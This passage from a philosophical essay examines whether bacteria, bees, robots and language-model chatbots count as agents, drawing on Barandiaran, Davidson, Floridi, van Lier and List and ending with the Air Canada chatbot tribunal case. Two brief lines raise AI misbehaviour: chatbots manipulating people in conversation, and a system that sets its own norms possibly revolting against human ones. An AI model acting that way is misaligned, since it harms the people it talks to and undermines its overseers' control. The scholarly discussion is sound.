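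The meaning of "central" is less clear in a cell with no nervous system. A robot vacuum cleaner has an obvious centre, its processor. If only the pattern of control mattered, the vacuum cleaner would be a clearer case of primitive agency than some single-celled creatures Burge had in mind. His definition mentions an organism, which would exclude the vacuum cleaner, but then we need to know why being an organism matters.

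### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), offer a reason. They begin with what they take to be common ground, that an agent does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment. They derive three conditions from this:

1. *Individuality*: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without needing an observer to draw the line.
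2. *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is an active source of what goes on between it and its surroundings, at least some of the time.
3. *Normativity*: it regulates this activity by norms of its own, so it can succeed or fail by its own standards.

They test these on several cases, including the following:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Is the norm its own? | Is it an agent? |
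|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| A person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The person with a tremor is an agent in other respects, but the table is about whether the tremor is something the person does.

The second condition is the hardest to state exactly. One might say that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. One might instead look for statistical signs that the agent influences its surroundings more than they influence it. But somebody diving off a cliff and somebody falling off it move in nearly the same way, apart from a split second at the start. Barandiaran and colleagues propose that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its environment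 affect each other:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E),\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S),\quad p\in Q.$$

$S$ is the state of the system and $E$ that of the environment. In the first two equations, each affects the other under a set of conditions $Q$. The third equation makes the relation asymmetric, because during some period $T$ the system itself alters one or more of those conditions, $p$. The diver uses muscles to end contact with the rock, then falls under gravity. The gliding bird similarly alters conditions with small movements of its wings. The proposal is incomplete, as its authors admit, because the person building the model often decides what to treat as a condition and what as an ordinary variable.

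The third condition depends on the possibility of failure. A bacterium can fail to find food, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. Without food, the chemical reactions that constitute the bacterium run down, so nobody has to set a standard for it. In living things, then, norms and individuality have the same source. By continually rebuilding itself and its membrane, a cell separates itself from its surroundings and makes some surroundings good for it and others bad.

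Barandiaran and colleagues use this to define agency without mentioning life. An agent must be a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would tend to run down if isolated from the rest. It must also adjust its exchanges with the environment in ways that help keep some of those processes going. A foraging honeybee clearly meets this definition.

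### A robot looking for its charger

A robot that drives to its charger when its battery is low also seems to look after itself. It easily meets the second condition, since it starts the trip itself and changes what it is in contact with. The other two are harder to meet. A factory made the robot's body, and that body does not depend on anything the robot does. If the robot spends a year with a flat battery, someone can recharge it and it will work again, whereas a bee that stops metabolising for long is dead. The designers set the rule that the battery should not run flat, and Barandiaran and colleagues say that systems which only satisfy norms imposed from outside are not models of agency.

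But taken literally, their definition seems to include the robot. The battery powers the motors, the motors take the robot to the charger, and the charger restores the battery. Each process depends on another and enables another, and each would stop if cut off from the rest. The robot also adjusts its driving in a way that keeps the loop going.

A footnote in *Defining Agency* probably closes this gap. It requires the regulation to emerge from the whole system, because a subsystem that follows a fixed norm regardless of the rest of the system's state acts like an external constraint. An instruction to return at 20 per cent charge is such a norm. The small robots that Steels and his students built come closer to meeting the requirement because they learned to recharge, but their bodies depended on recharging no more than the vacuum cleaner's does.

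Reflexes pose a difficulty for the footnote's requirement, because they help animals survive but run largely independently of the rest of the body. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open what to say about them. The requirement also seems to conflict with Burge's account. Burge wants behaviour to come from central capacities, so the robot's central processor counts in its favour by his standard but against it here.

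### Does this beg the question against machines?

On this definition, life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, so a robot can't be ruled out just because it isn't alive. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that habits might also form a self-sustaining network, in which each habit helps to maintain others and would fade if the rest disappeared. A robot with such habits might have norms of its own without having a metabolism, and they think robots could be useful for exploring this possibility. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) later applied the three conditions to language models and concluded, after examining how the models work, that they are not autonomous agents.

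Even so, the definition is modelled on living things, and Wong's complaint about chauvinism applies to it. Whether the definition is fair to machines depends on the argument for requiring agents to mark themselves off from their surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if an agent needed an observer to do this for it, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. This shows that some things must mark themselves off, but not that every agent must, because once there are people, they can draw a boundary around a robot. Barandiaran and colleagues also quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that an artefact has only a borrowed identity. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether an artefact can act.

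Bees raise a problem for tying norms to self-maintenance. A worker that stings a mammal to defend the nest usually dies. The attack is coordinated, has a target, and can succeed or fail, but it does not help to maintain the bee. The definition makes something an agent only with respect to a particular kind of exchange with its environment, so it seems to imply that a worker is an agent when it feeds but not when it stings. One could say that the colony is the agent when a worker stings. *Defining Agency* allows for agency at several levels at once, though it does not develop an account of collective agency. But a bee attacking an intruder looks at least as much like an agent as a bee drinking nectar. If the attacking bee is an agent, then something can act for an end that does not help to maintain it, and it is harder to dismiss a robot's ends just because they serve somebody else.

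### Davidson: no thought without language

Donald Davidson approached the matter from the other side. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he argued that only creatures with language can think. Combined with his theory of action, the argument runs:

1. To act for a reason, a creature must have beliefs.
2. To have beliefs, it must have the concept of a belief, as something that can be true or false.
3. To have that concept, it must have language.
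4. So only creatures with language act for reasons.

Davidson supported the second step with the example of surprise. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, then empty the pocket and find no coin. To be surprised, in his sense, you have to recognise that your belief was false, which is a thought about a belief. A creature that only changed its behaviour on finding the pocket empty would not show that it had this thought. The third step relies on the idea that interpreting one another's words is how people grasp the difference between what someone believes and what is true.

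The bee's dance doesn't meet this demand, because bees can use it to indicate a place but not to express that an earlier dance was mistaken. The bees that grew up without experienced dancers reduced their directional errors, but that is not the same as thinking they had been wrong, and they never corrected their distance errors.

In *Making Sense of Animals*, Susan Hurley argues that an animal can have reasons for acting that it has not conceptualised. Her account requires instead that the animal can separate means from ends, so that if one way of reaching an end fails, it can try another. Foraging bees show at least a little of this flexibility. When bees are slow to visit a distant feeder, Dong and colleagues recommend putting it at the hive entrance and moving it away gradually, first by a centimetre at a time and later by metres. The bees keep finding it, which they could not do by repeating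 a fixed sequence of movements. If the feeder moves too far at once, some bees fail to return, and the researchers have to move it back. The bees' flexibility is therefore limited, but Hurley's account does not require it to be unlimited.

Her objection seems strongest against the second step. Davidson may well be right that surprise, as he describes it, involves a thought about a belief, but a creature could have beliefs and replace them when they turn out to be wrong without being surprised in that sense. He would answer that we then have no good reason to speak of beliefs, since a simpler account of the creature's dispositions would be enough. This brings us back to Dennett's question of when describing a creature in terms of beliefs captures something that a simpler description misses.

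Davidson's view implies that a bee cannot act for reasons but a talking machine might, because his argument doesn't depend on what the machine is made of or whether it has to eat. Under the three biological conditions, the bee is an agent and a talking machine is not, unless it also maintains itself. Our choice between these criteria may therefore decide whether a machine counts as an agent before we have looked at it in any detail.

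One could try to keep both accounts by saying that they describe different kinds of agency. The bee would be a minimal agent, and Davidson's conditions would apply only to intentional agents. This works well for bees and people, but less well for a talking machine that met Davidson's conditions and did not maintain itself, because it would have the more demanding kind of agency without the simpler one. Sebo's scheme does not allow this, since each of his levels builds on the one below. But his lowest level does not require self-maintenance, so a machine might reach it by learning to pursue a goal its designers had set.

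### A shared world

Davidson thought that a thinker must not only produce sentences but also have a history of interacting with at least one other speaker and with things they can both respond to. He called this triangulation. Suppose a child says "table" when there is a table in the room. The cause might be the table, the light reaching the child's eyes or something in the child's brain, and the child's response alone does not determine which of these the word is about. An adult who responds both to the table and to the child's response picks out the table as their common cause. If one of them says "table" and the other sees only a box, they can also discover that one of them is mistaken.

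Two bees and a patch of flowers form a triangle of sorts, since the follower responds to the dancer and then to the flowers the dancer found. Davidson allowed that creatures without language can interact in this way. He thought such interaction was necessary for thought but not sufficient, because without language the creatures would still lack the idea of being wrong. A machine that handles language well but has no sensors has the opposite problem. It can exchange sentences with people about tables, but it never responds to a table that they can see too.

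## Chatbots and the claim of agency without intelligence

ChatGPT was a machine of this kind when OpenAI released it in 2022. It had no camera or body, but it could discuss tables, chess or the *Divine Comedy* with anyone who typed to it. Luciano Floridi, whose criteria make MENACE an agent at one level of description, concluded that programs like ChatGPT act successfully without any intelligence. If he is right, the main argument against machine agency fails in at least one of its first two steps, because either acting does not require having a reason or having a reason does not require understanding.

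### Training and conversation

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, takes a piece of text and gives every possible next word a probability. Strictly speaking, it works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-3, a predecessor of the first ChatGPT, had 50,257 of them to choose from. Barandiaran and Almendros explain the training with the sentence "Elephants don't play chess":

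1. The model starts with random numbers as its parameters, the settings that determine its output. GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. Given "Elephants don't play", it might rank "purple" highest.
2. The training program checks how much probability the model gave to the word that really came next, "chess".
3. It works out, for each parameter, which small change would have reduced the error, and makes those changes.
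4. It repeats this with other pieces of text. GPT-3's training text was about as long as two million books.

The usual measure of the error is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the right word. If $p$ is 0.001, the error is 6.9, and if $p$ is 0.9, the error is about 0.1. To write something, the model picks a word according to its probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again with the longer text.

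A model with only this training continues a text, which is often not what a user wants. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and developers adjust its parameters to make the kinds of answer people rated highly more likely. More recently, developers have also rewarded models for reasoning in writing before they answer, often with another AI system judging the steps or the results.

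Developers set a model's parameters through training before the public uses it, and the parameters stay the same during a conversation. The model can still adjust to what the user has said, because it reads the whole conversation so far before producing each new word. For example, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, imagine a model that doesn't know what multiplication is. If the user explains it as repeated addition, the model can multiply for as long as the explanation remains in the text. Barandiaran and Almendros compare such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and depends on his notes and photographs. Some chatbots keep notes on earlier conversations, which are also added to the text that the model reads.

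Training a chatbot is like adding and removing beads in MENACE's boxes, whereas a conversation only determines which box is in use. This comparison understates the effect of a conversation, since a chatbot can be taught a new game in one, while MENACE could not learn a different game from any position on the board.

### What Floridi claims

Floridi (2023) writes in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* that language models "do not think, reason or understand". They work on a text's form rather than its meaning, but they can use statistics to do what people do by understanding. He thinks they differ from parrots because they combine what they have absorbed in new ways. He compares them to the lazy students he used to teach at Oxford, who would take a little from each of a dozen references and produce a coherent essay without understanding much.

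Floridi calls chatbots agents because they can improve. A sea wave affects what it hits but cannot "learn" to affect it differently or better, whereas ChatGPT could, because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to adjust its answers. Floridi concludes that we have "liberated agency from intelligence". He says people have long lived with animals and believed in spirits but have never before dealt with an agent of this kind.

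A river that deepens its own bed also comes to flow differently. If the river, like the wave, is not an agent, then the contrast with ChatGPT must depend on ChatGPT's answers getting better, not just changing. A better answer is one closer to what the raters liked. The river has no such standard, but ChatGPT has one only because people supplied it, as Michie did for MENACE.

It is also unclear whether a chatbot learns, in Floridi's sense, when it answers somebody. A user who corrects it and then gets different answers will think its way of answering has changed. An engineer who can see the parameters will find that the same fixed rule turned text into probabilities before and after the correction. The same thing happened when we opened MENACE's matchboxes. By the criteria Floridi proposed with Sanders, the chatbot is adaptable at the user's level but not at the engineer's. The case for its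 agency is therefore no stronger than the case for MENACE's, though its behaviour is far more impressive.

Butlin's account does not require a machine to keep learning, but it does not clearly settle whether chatbots are agents. A model that has only learned to predict text does not qualify, and neither does the image classifier AlexNet, because in both cases training specified the right answer each time. Whether training on human feedback makes a difference depends on what counts as one output. If the whole answer is one output, it receives one rating, which resembles a bandit problem. If each word is an output, each changes the text from which the next one follows, and the rating arrives at the end, as in a game of noughts and crosses.

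In a 2025 article, Floridi developed his view into the thesis that very different kinds of system can be agents, which he calls the multiple realisability of agency. This would explain why a chatbot need not resemble a person or a bee to act. But the thesis mainly rules out supposed requirements for agency, so we still need criteria for what a system must have to be an agent.

### Does the user supply the intelligence?

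Some critics accept that people and chatbots get things done together but deny that this is agency without intelligence. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier argues that a chatbot produces nothing without a prompt, and nothing meaningful without a suitable prompt and a user who checks the result. She borrows the idea of collaborative agency from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who applied it to automated cars and weapons. In such a collaboration, the machine is a subordinate partner and a person supervises it. On this view, the agent that writes the text is the user and the model together, and it has intelligence because it includes a person.

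This describes some uses of a chatbot well. A historian who asks for a summary, notices a mistake and asks for a correction supplies much of the understanding. But someone who knows no Finnish, asks for a letter in Finnish and posts it unread supplies only the wish for a letter and the message it should convey. They have no knowledge of Finnish to contribute and could not have supervised the chatbot's use of the language. Van Lier limits her claim to the models of 2023, and it explains less when people check the output less.

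One could say instead that the intelligence came from the people who wrote the Finnish texts in the training data. Barandiaran and Almendros hold a view like this, reversing Floridi's slogan to describe language models as collective intelligence without agency. A model's abilities do come from human writing, but that doesn't settle whose abilities they are. A student of Finnish also learns it from other people, and once she has learned it we say that the knowledge is hers.

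Van Lier also objects that Floridi and Sanders call anything that changes its surroundings an agent, even an earthquake, and so lose the difference between an agent and a cause. This is unfair, since their three criteria are meant to exclude earthquakes. Floridi makes the same point in his contrast with the wave.

Van Lier's own proposal is still worth considering. Following the philosopher Helen Steward, she calls a system an agent only if some things are up to it. An animal has to eat, but it settles when to eat, which way to go and how fast. Van Lier adds an idea from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, that we can roughly predict what someone will do if we know their character, but they can always depart from the pattern. She thinks an agent's behaviour is both predictable and unpredictable in this way, depending on its kind, personal history and environment.

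Van Lier sees arguments on both sides of whether language models count as agents, and leaves the question open. She notes that their output is partly random and partly fixed by probabilities, which sounds like what Husserl had in mind. But the randomness comes from the final step, where the program draws a word at random, with more probable words more likely to be drawn. An engineer can turn this off, so that the model always picks the most likely word. It would be strange if that setting determined whether the model was an agent, and a random draw does not settle anything in Steward's sense either.

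Her question whether a model can choose not to respond is more useful. Chatbots decline requests in some contexts and not in others. They cannot ignore the user altogether, because the program runs whenever a prompt arrives. This need not matter on Steward's view, since an animal cannot choose to go without food indefinitely either. An agent only has to settle *how* it does what it must do, and a model that words a refusal one way rather than another at least appears to do that. It is as hard to say whether the model settles the wording, or its parameters and the prompt do, as it is to say whether a person settles what they do or their brain does.

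### The biological conditions applied to a chatbot

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models are not agents, using three conditions for agency that Barandiaran and his colleagues developed with bacteria in mind. They explain why a model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third.

A language model fails the condition of individuality because, unlike a bacterium, it does nothing to produce or maintain itself. Its activity does not even affect it, since its parameters stay fixed. It is also unclear what the individual would be. Candidates include the text passing through the network, the operations that transform that text, and the hardware, which would be unaffected if it ran something else or nothing.

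The model also has no norms of its own. Its developers chose the error measure that training reduced, and nothing happens to the model if it answers badly. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model never detects its mistakes unless someone prompts it to look for them. They accept that the output of a chatbot, which they call a "library-that-talks", has the structure of purposeful behaviour, because people with purposes wrote the training texts.

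A model mostly reacts instead of being the source of its interactions. A prompt starts it, and it runs until its answer is finished. But each word it generates becomes part of its input for the next, so it can steer itself to some extent, especially if it generates a plan first and then follows it. This is why Barandiaran and Almendros count the third failure as partial.

Barandiaran and Almendros's point about mistakes is the easiest to answer. They report that developers now build self-evaluation into reasoning models. Such a model may write out a calculation, find an error and redo it before the user sees anything. They could reply that the model does this because training rewarded it, so the norm still comes from outside. That is true, but the objection is then about where the norm came from, not whether the model can apply it, and an octopus did not choose its norms either. For Barandiaran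 and Almendros, the difference is that an octopus depends on meeting its norms.

The dispute again depends on whether an agent must maintain itself. The bee that dies stinging an intruder is a reason to doubt this, because it seems to act for an end other than its own survival. If self-maintenance is not required, the first two failures show that a language model is unlike an organism, which Floridi would accept, and only the partial third failure counts against its being an agent. If self-maintenance is required, a chatbot is not an agent, even if it can do everything a person can do at a keyboard.

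Barandiaran and Almendros do not rule out artificial agents, including forms of digital agency that nobody has yet discovered. They also see an advantage in present systems' inability to create their own norms, since a system that could do so could also revolt against ours.

### Degrees of agency, or a threshold?

John Symons and Syed Abumusab (2024) think that disputes like this one go wrong by looking for a single line between agents and everything else. In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, they argue that if agency requires intentions or consciousness, hardly any machine will count as an agent, and we lose the means to describe what machines do. They want to describe agency by degree and by the domain in which a system acts. A self-driving car may be good at controlling its speed and position but poor at dealing with other road users, whose expectations of how a driver should make way for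 an ambulance differ between Lisbon and San Francisco.

Chatbots have no bodies to steer, but they can manipulate people in conversation, compete in markets and change the options available to others. Symons and Abumusab conclude that chatbots are social agents, and that we need to call them that to judge their effects on friendships, marriages and institutions. One of their examples is CarynAI, a chatbot based on recordings of the influencer Caryn Marjorie, which was sold as a "virtual girlfriend" for a dollar a minute and had about 1,000 customers in May 2023. An airline's chatbot, discussed below, raises the further question of whether chatbots like this also assert or promise anything.

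Symons and Abumusab support their approach with the example of a car's anti-lock brakes, which release and reapply the pressure on a wheel too fast for a driver to notice. They argue that because we don't blame the driver for these adjustments, we should not tie responsibility to human kinds of agency. But we also don't blame the driver for the exact moment at which a worn brake cable snaps, and nobody would say the cable decided to snap. The driver's lack of control explains why we don't blame the driver, so the absence of blame does not show that the brakes acted.

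Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil reply that we still need a threshold, because treating something as an agent changes how we behave towards it. We trust people rather than just relying on them, as we do with machines. If a chatbot were an agent like us, we could let it work unsupervised, but if it only has some agent-like qualities, we should keep checking its output and have fail-safes ready.

For van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, what an agent does must depend on its accessible history, meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual, on its repertoire of possible actions, and on its environment. Its actions must change these in turn, and it must be able to form new goals while pursuing those it started with. They give the example of octopuses that have learned that they catch more prey in the company of certain fish, and that might then set out to find the fish first. They require neither life nor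 consciousness. They exclude single-celled organisms because they think a cell's reactions depend on its kind and not on its own experience, so they don't count the bacterium, Barandiaran's standard example of an agent, as one.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents, since people still decided what the models learned and how. The closest case was a simulated village in which 25 characters, each run by ChatGPT with a stored record of its experiences, made plans and talked to one another. They think one could call these characters genuine agents inside the simulation. The researchers who built the village disagreed and compared the characters to animated Disney characters.

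The argument from trust does not establish a sharp line, because trust also comes in degrees. We trust a twelve-year-old with some things and not others, and with more as she grows up. But Symons and Abumusab still need to say what varies by degree. A chatbot may influence people more than a cat does, but so does the price of oil, which is not an agent. Their examples show that machines affect social life in ways worth distinguishing. To show that the machines act, Symons and Abumusab would have to identify features that make something more of an agent. Leonard Dung attempts this with his list of dimensions, which will be useful for robots directed by language models.

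### The case from explanation

All the critics so far have used demanding ideas of agency against Floridi. Christian List, a philosopher in Munich, starts from a fairly demanding one and reaches a conclusion more favourable to machines. According to List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency*: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
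- *Alternative possibilities*: it has different courses of action open to it.
- *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

The first condition is close to the standard theory of action, so anything with free will in List's sense is an agent in the sense that philosophers have disputed. To find out whether a system qualifies, List uses a modified version of Dennett's intentional stance. For Dennett, a system is a believer if we can successfully predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. List thinks this leaves too much to the observer. In his view, if the best explanation of a system's behaviour treats it as an agent, this is evidence that it is one, but not what makes it one. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but doesn't give them the ability.

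A critic may say that a language model only produces likely words and has no beliefs. In reply, List uses an argument from Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. Training rewards a model only for predicting text, but an accurate picture of the world helps with that, so training may well produce internal states that function as beliefs. Whether it has done so is an empirical question, and there is some evidence that it has. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found units inside language models that reliably encode where places are and when things happened.

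Alternative possibilities look harder to find in a computer, where each state fixes the next. List answers that this holds only for a complete description. A description of a person's beliefs and goals leaves out most of what is happening in the brain, so it fits many brain states, which may lead to different actions. Several actions are therefore possible at the level of beliefs and goals, even if physics allows only one. The same is true of a program, but also of a tossed coin, which can land either way if we leave out the exact forces. This condition therefore excludes very little, so the other two must exclude most of the things that are not agents.

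On List's test, a mental state causally controls an action if the action would not have occurred without that state and would still have occurred with it in similar circumstances. In his example, a person raises an arm to vote yes. Without the intention to vote yes, the arm would have stayed down, and with the same intention but a slightly different brain state, it would still have gone up. The intention therefore explains the movement better than any exact pattern of nerve activity does. A language model meets the condition if something like a goal explains its output better than the details of its parameters do.

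List's view also offers a reply to van Lier's point about prompts. A system that waits for a prompt may be like a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the time. This is a good reply to the objection that someone must start the machine, but it does not address the worry that the prompt also supplies the goal, which was the problem with SHRDLU.

List's own example of a chess computer raises a more serious difficulty. The computer considers moves and picks the one with the highest value, so it seems to choose. List denies that it has free will, because we can explain it equally well as a fixed rule that takes each board position to the next. But a language model with the randomness turned off is also a fixed rule, which takes each text to a longer one. List says that if a system is too complex for such an explanation to be practical, we may have to treat it as a chooser. The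 chess computer and the language model would then differ only in how hard they are for us to understand. If engineers found a simple account of how a language model works, it might no longer count as a chooser, just as MENACE stopped being an agent when we looked into the boxes.

List could reply that a good agential explanation captures patterns that are real whether or not we can follow the details. That seems right, and it is why we still count people as agents even as neuroscience progresses. But the reply applies to the chess computer too, since "it is protecting its queen" also captures a real pattern. List would then have to count the chess computer as an agent or find another reason not to.

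Unlike chess computers, chatbots have learned from text by people who had beliefs and desires, so we should expect what they write to fit the intentional stance whether or not the chatbots have beliefs and desires themselves. Symons and Abumusab also warn that companies have an interest in building systems that exploit our readiness to see agents. Success in ordinary conversation is therefore weaker evidence of agency than findings about what is inside the model, like those of Gurnee and Tegmark.

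List does not claim that any current system has free will. But if a chatbot meets his first condition, it has beliefs and goals. Floridi would then be right that it acts but wrong that it acts without thinking.

### Do the strongest systems still lack intelligence?

Floridi supported his claim that chatbots lack intelligence partly by pointing to their mistakes. Early in 2023 he asked ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, and it failed to identify her as Laura. He also mentioned invented references, trouble with simple arithmetic (including the numbers in crochet instructions), and an error in a demonstration of Google's chatbot Bard that cost the company over $100 billion in stock value. He expected developers to correct particular mistakes, but he took the Laura case to illustrate that ChatGPT understands nothing of what it processes.

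This no longer describes what the strongest models can do. The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems maintained by the research institute Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the 43 problems in the corrected version of that tier. When the tier appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent.

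Mathematics, however difficult, is still a specialism, and general intelligence also requires coping with unfamiliar situations. ARC-AGI-3 tests this more directly by putting the player into small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of these environments, but when the test came out in March 2026, no leading model scored more than about half a per cent.

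By September the result depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives two scores for the same model on the same day. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that let it use OpenAI's own features for managing the text it reads. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models.

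The gap makes sense because a model's parameters do not change while it plays. Anything it learns about a game has to stay in its input text, so its score depends heavily on how well that text is managed. Which score is the right one therefore depends on whether we are asking about the model alone or the model together with its note-keeping. Barandiaran and Almendros had trouble saying where a language model begins and ends, and here the choice of boundary changes the score by 37 percentage points.

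People who accept the same scores still disagree about whether those scores show general intelligence. List reports that, before any of these results, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that later generations would recognise the leading language models of the time as the first real examples of general intelligence, because these models covered many topics, tasks and languages and could handle images and sound as well as text. OpenAI says that Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3, but the ARC Prize Foundation says that it is not claiming that Astra has artificial general intelligence. Expansión reports in *AGI has arrived* (September 2026) that the psychologist Gary Marcus disputes that Astra has it.

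Part of the disagreement is over how much general intelligence requires. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) uses a definition that requires a system to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that such a system arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050. There is also evidence of real gaps in what AI agents can do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

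But most people could not have done that research either, and most would fail the institute's definition. These standards require exceptional ability across many fields. By the milder definition we have been using, which requires only breadth and the ability to cope with the unfamiliar, it is hard to deny that the strongest systems have at least some general intelligence. Their abilities remain uneven, and nearly all the evidence comes from tasks on a computer. Even so, unlike the ChatGPT of 2023, a chatbot built on one of these models is not a clear example of a machine without general intelligence.

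### Agency without understanding

If "intelligence" means performance, Floridi's thesis is probably false of the strongest systems. Legg and Hutter would say it is false, since they judge intelligence only by how well an agent reaches its goals. The thesis can still hold as a claim that chatbots act, and may act very well, without understanding what their words or their situation mean. This reading fits Floridi's statements that acting successfully no longer requires a system to "understand, reflect, consider or grasp anything", and that the programs handle form and not meaning. Searle made a similar point about form and meaning, but he concluded that the robot in his thought experiment does not act, whereas Floridi concludes that acting does not require meaning.

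Floridi's examples cannot support this version. If ChatGPT's failure to name Laura was evidence that it understood nothing, then its successors' correct answers to such questions, and to far harder ones, should be some evidence that they understand something. Searle avoids this conclusion by denying that right answers are ever enough to show understanding. Someone who agrees with him can hold that the latest models understand nothing, but must then explain why ChatGPT's wrong answers seemed relevant.

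The remaining argument is about how language models work. They use statistics on the forms of words, and Floridi thinks that such a process has nothing to do with meaning. Barandiaran and Almendros, who disagree with him on most other points, give two reasons to doubt this inference. First, a neuroscientist can also describe a brain as a collection of simple random processes, so we cannot infer what the whole can do from a description of its basic mechanism. Second, a table of which words tend to follow which could never work, because there could not be enough text to fill it. A model has to compress its training text into something more structured, and that structure might amount to some understanding.

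They also question whether the Chinese Room is a reliable guide at this scale. They estimate that GPT-3 would need about 350 trillion calculations to read a short essay and summarise it. A person doing one calculation every ten seconds, forty hours a week, would take around 500 million years, so Searle would need millions of lifetimes to hand out his first character. Searle could correctly reply that the argument never depended on speed. But part of its force comes from how easily we can picture a man with a rulebook and see that nothing in the room understands Chinese, and nobody can picture a man following rules for 500 million years.

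None of this shows that chatbots understand. A model trained on text alone is in some ways like Harnad's learner with a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, and Barandiaran and Almendros point out that adding pictures only gives it a larger library if it cannot move about and see what happens. The claim that chatbots act without understanding is still defensible, but it now needs one argument that they act and another that they don't understand. Acting without understanding is not a new idea, since a honeybee may do the same. It is harder to believe that something could solve research problems in mathematics without understanding any mathematics, and the mistakes of 2023 no longer make that easier to believe.

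## An airline's chatbot gives wrong advice: who spoke?

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offered reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the family, and Moffatt asked the website's chatbot about them. According to its reply, anyone who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced rate, and should "kindly do so within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". This was wrong, and the reply included a link to a page of the website where the airline ruled out requests made after travel.

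According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), Moffatt then bought two one-way tickets, for 794.98 and 845.38 Canadian dollars, applied for the reduced rate within a week, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February an employee admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund, so Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims of up to $5,000, as the law firm Lerners notes.

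If an employee had given this advice by phone, it would be obvious who had spoken. With a chatbot, one could say that the chatbot told Moffatt something false, that the airline did, or that nobody told Moffatt anything.

### What the tribunal decided

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. It did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity that was, in his words, not the airline's, "responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission". He replied that the chatbot was just a part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

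Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, for which Moffatt had to show that:

1. Air Canada owed them a duty of care;
2. its representation was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
3. it made the representation negligently;
4. they reasonably relied on it; and
5. they lost money as a result.

He found for Moffatt on all five. Air Canada had pointed out that the correct information was elsewhere on its site, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees. (By his own figures the two tickets cost $1,640.36, not the $1,630.36 he used, so the award seems to be ten dollars short.)

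None of the five conditions concerns what the chatbot believed or intended, and Rivers could have reached the same result about a misprinted sign. His decision settles who pays, but not whether a chatbot can be an agent in the philosophical sense, since companies are also liable for much of what their employees do at work, and employees are certainly agents. Business Law Today notes that this was not a court decision, but describes it as a reminder that companies remain liable for "the actions of their AI tools". That phrase describes the chatbot as both a tool and something that acts, which causes no legal problem.

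We also don't know what kind of program it was, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about it. The conversation took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have displayed a sentence that an employee had written. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the decision an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. If an employee wrote the sentence, the chatbot only repeated it, as a lift plays a recorded announcement. The philosophical question is harder if a language model composed the advice, so we will suppose one did.

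### Grice on meaning something

The British philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of what it takes to mean something by one's words. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, summarise his 1957 version as it applies to assertion. The speaker must intend:

1. to produce a belief in the hearer;
2. the hearer to recognise this intention; and
3. the hearer to form the belief partly because of that recognition.

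Suppose an airline employee wants a customer to know about the 90-day rule but isn't allowed to mention it. She puts a copy of the rule where he will see it and hopes he thinks she left it there by accident. She has the first intention but not the other two, and she hasn't told him anything. If she instead says "You have 90 days", she also wants him to see that she is trying to inform him and to believe her partly for that reason.

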